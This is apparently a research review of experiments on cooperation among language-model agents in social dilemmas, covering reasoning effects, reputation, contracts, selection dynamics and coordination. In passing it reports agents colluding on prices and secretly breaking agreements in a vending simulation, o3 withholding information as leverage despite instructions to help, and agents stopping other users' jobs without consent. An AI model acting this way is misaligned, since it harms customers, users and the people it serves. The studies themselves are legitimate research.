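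Glass uses strategies written in prose instead of code. One player either splits 60 units equally with another or takes them all. A language model makes this choice by reading both players' strategies and applying the first player's. Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the amount received, so receiving a share is worth about five times what the other player gives up by sharing. Nine strategies played one another, and the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, ahead of only always taking. Two other language models agreed with at least 96% of the first model's 81 decisions.

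The language model applies each strategy as written, so no player can promise to share and then take. The outcome also depends on how the model interprets the text. When two players would each share only if the other would, their strategies are consistent with both sharing or both taking, and the model chose sharing.

#### Cooperating with a similar agent

Agents may not need to read a partner's strategy if they know it reasons as they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by giving nine language models a score for how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and most of this change had occurred by 60–80%.

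Some models treated the score as the probability s that their partner would make the same choice, and assumed the partner would otherwise defect. In the donation game, cooperating then has an expected payoff of sb − c and defecting has a payoff of zero, so an agent that reasons this way cooperates when s is above c/b, or 0.25. This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. A calculating agent that takes its partner's move as given defects at any score, as GPT-5.4 mini did.

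The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A defector could therefore exploit models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 by presenting a high score that revealed nothing about how the defector would play. Models that assessed similarity themselves from a partner's answers and reasoning also tended to overestimate it. They rated each other as highly similar even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed.

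## How language-model agents play when they reason more

If agents cooperate less when they can easily calculate best responses, language models that reason more should cooperate less in one-shot dilemmas. Experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly found this. Later experiments suggest that many models don't play best responses even when they can identify them.

### One-shot games with and without reasoning

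In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first had GPT-4o play a public goods game once with three other players. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model that normally answers without long reasoning. Each player could contribute 100 points or keep them. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four players, so a contributor got back 50 of its own 100 points. The prompt didn't name the game or set a goal, and it described strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain.

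GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Contributions fell by more than half when it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers, with and without reasoning. For Anthropic, they tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off and on. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials of the public goods game and 100 trials of a prisoner's dilemma in which a player could give up 100 points to give a partner 200.

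| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

Models cooperated less with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

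Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When one player had taken points from another, the reasoning model o1 paid to punish the taker in 59% of trials, while GPT-4o did so in 98%. In the ultimatum game, however, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was further from the best response than DeepSeek-V3. R1 demanded at least 22% of the sum on average, while V3 demanded 10%.

In the third experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o agents cooperated at a very high rate throughout, and groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o's cooperation rate began at 95% and o1's at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 somewhat more, and the groups' overall rate ended below 50%. This resembles what happens when free-riders join players who match each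 other's contributions.

Within mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. Groups of four o1 agents averaged 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932. These totals presumably leave out points that agents kept, because keeping everything earns at least half as much as full cooperation, and 740 is less than a fifth of 3,932.

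### Choosing whether to allow punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would also help enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. The experimenters multiplied the tokens contributed to each group by 1.6 and divided the total evenly among its members.

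If all seven agents join the same group, each token contributed returns 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent that withholds all 20 gains about 15.4 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three from another member. If the other six each spent one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by withholding.

Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 94% of its tokens, and three other conventional models contributed 69–74%. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 27% (o1-mini) and 63% (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting). Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions almost every time, while o1-mini chose it 28% of the time. On average, o1-mini agents earned 39.8 tokens per round. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed, and 52 if everybody had contributed everything.

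Newer models often defect in one-shot games. Most of those that Kundu and colleagues tested defected when they had no similarity score, and newer models also often defected in the CoopEval benchmark's one-shot games. In repeated games, newer models often cooperate, even when they know which round is last.

### Whether calculation is the cause

GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, and training may matter more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% without reasoning. Li and Shirado suggest, but didn't test, that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, and that reasoning methods may carry over competitive strategies from games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

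Comparisons within a single model avoid the problem, but their results differ. Extra reasoning steps cut GPT-4o's cooperation by more than half, whereas extended thinking lowered Claude's by only 4 to 6 percentage points. In the game with sanctions, o3-mini contributed 46% of its tokens at the low reasoning setting, 55% at medium and 63% at high, but the share of decisions to contribute a quarter or less also rose, from 7% at low to 30% at high. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once, so this is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

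The prompts may explain part of the change in GPT-4o. GPT-4o was told to write its own list of reasoning steps, and one list ended with ensuring self-interest, a goal that wasn't in the game's instructions. Asking the model to reflect and respond again may also suggest that its first answer was wrong. A useful control would be to have the model answer twice, with no mention of outcomes in the prompt.

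Neither study's prompt specified what the agents should maximize. A model that reasons at length about such a prompt may be working out what the experimenter wants as well as which action earns the most points. If it concludes that it should collect points for itself, reasoning will lower cooperation by changing the model's goal, even if the model could identify the best response without reasoning.

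Models may also recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook's answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues called the game a public goods game in their prompt, and agents whose cooperation declined over time cited Nash equilibrium much more often than those whose cooperation grew. The name can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Shirado left it out of their prompts. Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini also behaved much as before when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the game as a story. But a model could recognise the game from its payoffs alone. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that their ten-round game would repeat, partly because the models might have read that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games.

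### Withholding help that is free to give

If models defect because they calculate that they will gain from it, they should have no reason to defect when they gain nothing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested such a case. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request pieces and send copies for free. They earned money only from tasks they submitted, so sending information didn't affect the sender's earnings. Every agent's instructions were to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

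A model's general capability, measured by its rating in a public ranking of chatbots, did not predict how much its group produced (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents achieved 79% of the possible output, compared with 50% for o3-mini and 17% for the more capable o3.

Groups of o3 agents completed an average of 34.4 tasks, or 17% of the 204 completed by a program that requested, shared and submitted everything as soon as it could. That percentage measures output, not how often o3 cooperated. The o3 agents sent truthful answers to about 60% of requests. They submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they had all the information, so part of the shortfall came from poor execution.

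Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. Groups of o3 agents reached 95% of the possible output when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. This suggests that o3 was withholding information, but the automated requests may have changed behaviour too. Groups of o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet their output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests.

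The agents' private notes support the first explanation for o3. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information a bargaining chip. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote any such notes. Withholding could raise an agent's own earnings only by pushing a reluctant partner to trade, and every agent had instructions to help. Withholding therefore looks more like a negotiating habit than a best response.

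Payoffs still made a difference, even though the agents had nothing to lose by helping one another. When agents received a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, the output of o3 groups nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. An operator whose agents fail to help one another may therefore get good results from a small reward.

### When payoffs change but the best response doesn't

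Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves all best responses unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test five newer models. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, instructed to minimise its own total penalty. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten values between 0.01 and 1,000.

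Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale, and the other four models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points. The agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, so backward induction would have led two calculating agents to defect in every round. But no model's average cooperation rate fell below 27% at any scale.

When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative. Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B did so at every scale.

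In all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, so the agents weren't simply reciprocating. This difference was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and much larger for the others. Four models were still more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, but Qwen3-235B was less likely to.

Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the way models process decimals and the parts of the prompt that don't change with the penalties, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. The results suggest caution about any single cooperation rate, including those in the studies of reasoning models, since different units might have produced a different rate.

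### A game with a changing risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game in which the group's best strategy depends on a stated risk, p. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and destroys everything they have left.

If every player contributes 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing therefore gives the group a higher expected payoff only when p is above 0.5.

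When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive risk, from 10% to 100%. Players who strongly dislike risk might do this even at 10%. But four of the models also contributed at zero risk, which makes no sense because contributing then benefits nobody.

The original prompt didn't state a goal. In another version, the researchers removed suggestive wording and told agents that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per agent.

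| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Most of the change at zero risk came from stating the goal, since removing the suggestive wording had little effect by itself. This fits the idea that models partly guess what they are expected to do in an experiment. Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

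Being able to compute which action pays more is not enough to turn a model into a calculating agent. In conversations separate from the game, Huynh and colleagues asked models whether contributing 2 per round and reaching the target paid more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game, which used the original prompt, hardly changed.

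#### Partners that follow a script

Each model also played with five scripted partners, for a total of 1,000 games. In 700 of these, the only best response was to contribute nothing, and no model did so. The models played optimally in 186 games, and in all of those the best response was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

Some of the early contributions may have been reasonable because the agents didn't know that their partners were following scripts, but this doesn't justify contributing after the outcome was certain. When its partners always gave the maximum, Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 16.2 units after the group had already reached the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always stopped in time.

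Qwen3-235B made a mistake that looks like the first step of backward induction. With partners who always contributed an equal share, it typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the group 2 units short. It had 22 units before the tenth round. Giving 2 would have let it keep 20 for certain, while giving nothing left it with an average of 22(1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything. That average is less than 20 whenever p is above 1/11, and the lowest risk in these games was 10%, so giving nothing was never the best response.

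One such agent can cause a group of otherwise reliable contributors to miss the target. Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game, but five of them playing with one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which contributed slightly more than necessary, could make up the shortfall.

Whether selection would remove such an agent depends on the size of the population. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their experiments to simulate agents that imitate higher earners. In a population of six, which always played as one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B because it contributed less than the rest of its group. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate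 and high risk.

The Qwen and Grok models in this study were versions without extended reasoning, so longer reasoning might have brought their play closer to a best response.

### Extortionate and generous partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, compared three small reasoning models with two small conventional ones. The models played 30 rounds against extortionate and generous programs based on those that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had used with students. The students had cooperated 33.5 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones.

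The gap varied widely among the reasoning models, from 53 points for Qwen3-8B to 33 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Olmo 3. The conventional models barely distinguished between the two kinds of program. One of them, Llama 3.1, cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated, which would make it easy to exploit.

Against extortionate programs, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, where both sides earned little. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows how this could happen. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Qwen3-8B treated its partner's probability of cooperating, p, as fixed regardless of its own move. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p, while defecting has an expected payoff of 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is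 always higher.

This is a correct best response in a one-round game, but in a 30-round game it ignores how defecting affects the partner's later moves. Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that maximizing its payoff in one round might not produce the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and its cooperation with extortionate ones then rose from 53 to 80 points. The model cooperated steadily with the generous programs but still stopped cooperating with the extortionate ones. Its cooperation with the generous programs fits the view that calculating agents cooperate with reciprocators. The same reminder did not make the conventional model distinguish better between partners.

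Reasoning also went with more cooperation in other parts of the study. In single-round games without information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the conventional models 20%, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. In groups of five where two agents were instructed to keep cooperating, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but conventional models showed no consistent increase. These models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

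### Making and breaking price agreements

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which language models manage competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the latest test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 traded for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

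The sellers face a social dilemma. If customers always choose the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, each seller earns about 22 cents per customer by keeping to the agreement, while one that undercuts the others earns 64 cents. If the other two would respond to undercutting by selling at $1.50 from the next day on, keeping to the agreement earns more when the chance of another day's trading is above about 66%. The chance is much higher than that for most of a simulated year, so undercutting immediately would be a best response only if Sol expected the others to retaliate weakly or to undercut it soon.

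Retaliation may also come late. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't reveal this for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3.

Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These are counts, not rates, so a model that made more agreements had more opportunities to break them. The test didn't compare the models with versions that reasoned less. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson also pointed out that it is unclear whether the models recognised the situation as an experiment.

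Keeping a price-fixing agreement would have harmed customers, who could save up to 65 cents a bottle if competition drove the price down to $1.50. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. A norm of keeping agreements would have made these arrangements last longer. Developers who want cooperative agents must therefore also decide whom those agents should cooperate with.

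Earlier tests suggest that this behaviour doesn't change steadily as models improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less and made less money than its predecessors. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the newer Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' conduct. Differences in training could explain such reversals more easily than steady improvement in calculating ability could.

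## How populations of language-model agents evolve under different rules

Models that defect in a one-shot dilemma may cooperate under other rules. Whether a population of them keeps cooperating also depends on which models earn the most and spread.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas with every combination of partners: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Every model was told to maximize its own points, as a calculating agent would.

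In one-shot games, all the newer models defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so even without reasoning, which means long reasoning can't be the only cause. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms under which cooperation can be an equilibrium. The simplest is repetition, which lets players retaliate because they face the same partner again. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and players saw the previous three rounds.

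Reputation works even when partners change every round. Suppose the lending agents lend only to partners in good standing, and an agent loses its standing by refusing to lend to such a partner. Refusing saves an agent 1 tonight but loses it 3 on every later night, so lending is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.25, the same threshold as with a regular partner. To apply this rule, agents must know whom a partner refused, because an agent keeps its standing if it refuses someone in bad standing. Tewolde and colleagues tested one version of reputation that showed agents their partner's recent rounds and another that also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

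Mediation can support cooperation even if the agents meet only once. Each agent can delegate its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator lends for both agents if both delegate, and refuses to lend for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other earns 3 by delegating too and at most 0 by acting for itself.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents accept a contract under which any agent that lends collects 2 from the other. If both lend, the payments cancel and each earns 3. An agent that refuses to lend to a lender gets 4 but pays 2, so it earns 2. An agent that lends to a refuser loses 1 but collects 2, so it earns 1, whereas it would earn nothing if it also refused. Lending therefore earns 1 more than refusing whatever the other agent does, and it would earn more under any payment larger than c, the cost of lending.

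In the experiments, the players themselves proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which to use. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms because, for example, players can reject every contract.

### Selection with and without a mechanism

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six models.

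| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
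| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Selection for payoff made cooperation nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts, but removed the little that existed without a mechanism. In the repeated public goods game, for example, members of the final population earned about 1.50 per round, the full cooperative payoff. GPT-5.2 would have earned only 1.29 in that population, so selection worked against it.

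These results support the view that calculating agents cooperate when their partners give them reason to. The models mostly explained their choices by citing their own payoffs and the strategic equilibrium. They almost never cited a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow social norms. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that selection preserves a commitment to fairness.

Contracts may produce unequal results. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1.00 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. The estimates are very uncertain because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times.

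However, replicator dynamics can't introduce new types, and nobody trained an agent to exploit the survivors. Near-universal cooperation after selection shows that none of the six models could profit by defecting, but a model outside that group might be able to.

### When partners keep changing

Cooperation was much weaker when players had a new partner every round. In the traveler's dilemma, groups with reputation did no better than groups with no mechanism. Giving players fuller records reduced average payoffs, although in theory those records help them tell justified refusals from selfish ones.

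Under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the continuation probability was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories poorly. They could not run replicator dynamics for reputation, the mechanism that most resembles a market of strangers, so the effect of selection under it is unknown.

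Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an earlier test of selection in 2024. Their agents played a donation game in which they could see information about a partner's past behaviour, and each model played only with copies of itself. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the game had a fixed length, so agents that used backward induction would have defected.

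*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the central record with gossip. In its donation game, no two agents met more than once, and the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation is an equilibrium if recipients report truthfully, donors help only those with a clean record, and agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one, where c is what a donor gives up by helping and b is what the recipient gains.

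In the version with no fixed end, six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip, and GPT-4o mini cooperated most, at 36%. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models still mostly defected, while some conventional models often cooperated. The reasoning models thus responded more to incentives. They mostly defected when cooperation was not an equilibrium, but when gossip made it one, they cooperated about as often as the conventional models (85% on average, compared with 87%).

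Several differences could explain why gossip worked better than the records in CoopEval. Zhu and colleagues' agents shared a single underlying model, so they probably interpreted messages in similar ways. They also valued future rounds highly, with each round worth 0.99 as much as the one before. The wording of the messages mattered too, since cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced them with a bare 0 or 1 and did not say which was good.

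Gossip also limited exploitation. Agents gradually stopped helping an agent that always defected, and most models outscored a pair of defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else. But recipients never met the same donor again, so they had no direct reason to report truthfully. The system may depend on agents reporting honestly out of habit, and selection for payoff might not preserve that habit.

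### Competition between written strategies

Models can also commit to a whole strategy before play begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, then converted these into programs. In each match, each agent drew one of the 25 programs written for its attitude and played 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 agents evolved through a Moran process until only one attitude remained.

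Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the test with four newer models (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6), using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Both studies used three styles of prompt: a direct request, a realistic scenario without game-theory terms, and a request followed by self-critique. The table shows the range, across all models and prompts, of how often aggressive agents took over. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

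| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers if payoffs didn't matter | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, noise | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, noise | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without noise, aggressive agents always took over less often than expected by chance, even when they started as the majority. When populations started with equal numbers of cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of newer models and prompts, and neutral agents won most often in the other two. Cooperative and neutral agents were hard to tell apart. Willis and colleagues found that both usually cooperated first and then followed something like tit-for-tat, so these populations in effect started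 with eight reciprocators and four aggressors.

Noise raised the number of aggressive takeovers for every combination of newer model and prompt, partly because it disrupts cooperation between reciprocators. In the 2025 study, two cooperative agents using strategies requested directly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 2.99 per round without noise and 2.07 with it. Noise can also make deliberate defection look like a mistake. With noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive takeovers exceeded 67% in three of the twelve newer combinations, but only two, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, were clearly above what chance would produce.

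#### What self-critique changes

For all four newer models, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its strategies brought aggressive agents' payoffs closer to those of cooperative agents. The table compares this with the direct request. The takeover results are for populations that began with eight aggressive agents and no noise.

| Model | Aggressive payoff ÷ cooperative payoff, direct | After self-critique | Aggressive takeovers, direct | After self-critique |
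|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.82 | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.93 | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 | 0.58 | 22% | 28% |

Zúñiga Bolívar warns that self-critique could make aggressive populations more likely, and the takeover rates support this. But after self-critique, Claude's aggressive agents still earned less than its cooperative agents against every type of opponent. The difference was too small for selection to overcome the aggressive agents' head start, so the result moved closer to chance.

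The aggressive strategies had also become less harmful. When two of Claude's aggressive agents played each other, each earned 1.00 per round before self-critique and 2.43 afterwards. Constant mutual defection gives each agent 1 per round, and full cooperation gives 3. More thought about how to be aggressive therefore made Claude's strategies more cooperative. The payoff rose much less for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 1.02 to 1.07.

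These comparisons use one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Each company's model converted its own strategies into code, so differences between companies may partly reflect the models' programming ability.

### Why larger groups did worse

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar method. Six models wrote strategies for 20-round games, under instructions to be either collective or exploitative. In a simulation of 512 users, the highest earners kept their model and instruction, and the others tended to copy successful users. One in ten of these copies then changed at random.

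| Game | Group size | Most common instruction at the end | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Exploitative in all 100 runs | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Exploitative in all 100 runs | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Exploitative in all 100 runs | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Exploitative in all 100 runs | 20% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Collective in all 100 runs | 73% |
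| Shared resource | 64 | Exploitative in all 100 runs | 5% |

In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, players choose how much to take from a stock that can recover only if they limit what they take. Here, changing the group size alone reversed the result; the models, payoffs and selection method stayed the same.

Reciprocity is harder to sustain in large groups because an agent can't withhold cooperation from one member without hurting the rest. Suppose 90% of agents cooperate only while everyone else in their group does, and the other 10% always defect. The chance that a conditional cooperator is grouped only with other conditional cooperators is 90% in a pair, 73% in a group of four, and about 0.13% in a group of 64.

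Group size doesn't fully explain the difference, because exploitative agents also won the public goods game in groups of four. That simulation began with half of its users choosing exploitation, whereas the balanced pairwise tests began with a third of agents aggressive. Random changes kept reintroducing exploitation, while a Moran run ended as soon as one attitude took over. The games also lasted only 20 rounds, which leaves less time for retaliation to outweigh an early gain. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

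The finding that newer models worsen outcomes applies when users ask for exploitation. When every user did so in the public goods game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible payoff, while groups using the older DeepSeek R1 still did well. But when every user asked for collective behaviour, Claude was the only model to get the most from the shared resource at every group size. Claude's strategies differed greatly between the two instructions, unlike those of the small, older Mistral 7B, which hardly differed. Part of the apparent decline in cooperation may therefore be an improvement in following instructions.

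Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both lines of research, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. When agents played in pairs, the aggressive strategies it produced on direct request took over only 2% of balanced populations. In the shared resource game, groups using it came close to the worst possible outcome unless most users asked for collective behaviour.

### When agents fail to coordinate

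Agents with good incentives can still do badly if they can't coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when their agents could message each other.

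With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. As team size rose from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Some agents put their own users first. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because an agent had set priorities. A norm against interfering with other users' jobs can protect individual users but leave the group worse off.

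Many of the failures had little to do with selfishness. In the group bookings, someone had almost always told the agent making the final booking about a user's special request, but the message was in that agent's working context by the time it booked in only 47–67% of cases. Blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. In the clinic, explicit rules about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

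Selection could fill a population with copies of one model. This could make another kind of coordination failure more common, in which identical agents may get in each other's way even if they all have good intentions. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs without extra information, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. The different numbers barely changed how often agents requested the most popular option overall, but they spread those requests more evenly among groups.

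### How deployed agents are replaced

In all the simulations of selection, agents spread because they earn more in the game. A company choosing a model also considers its price and how well it writes code or answers customers, so a model's cooperativeness may have little effect on how widely it is adopted. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* assumes that users can see what others earn, and leaves out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching.

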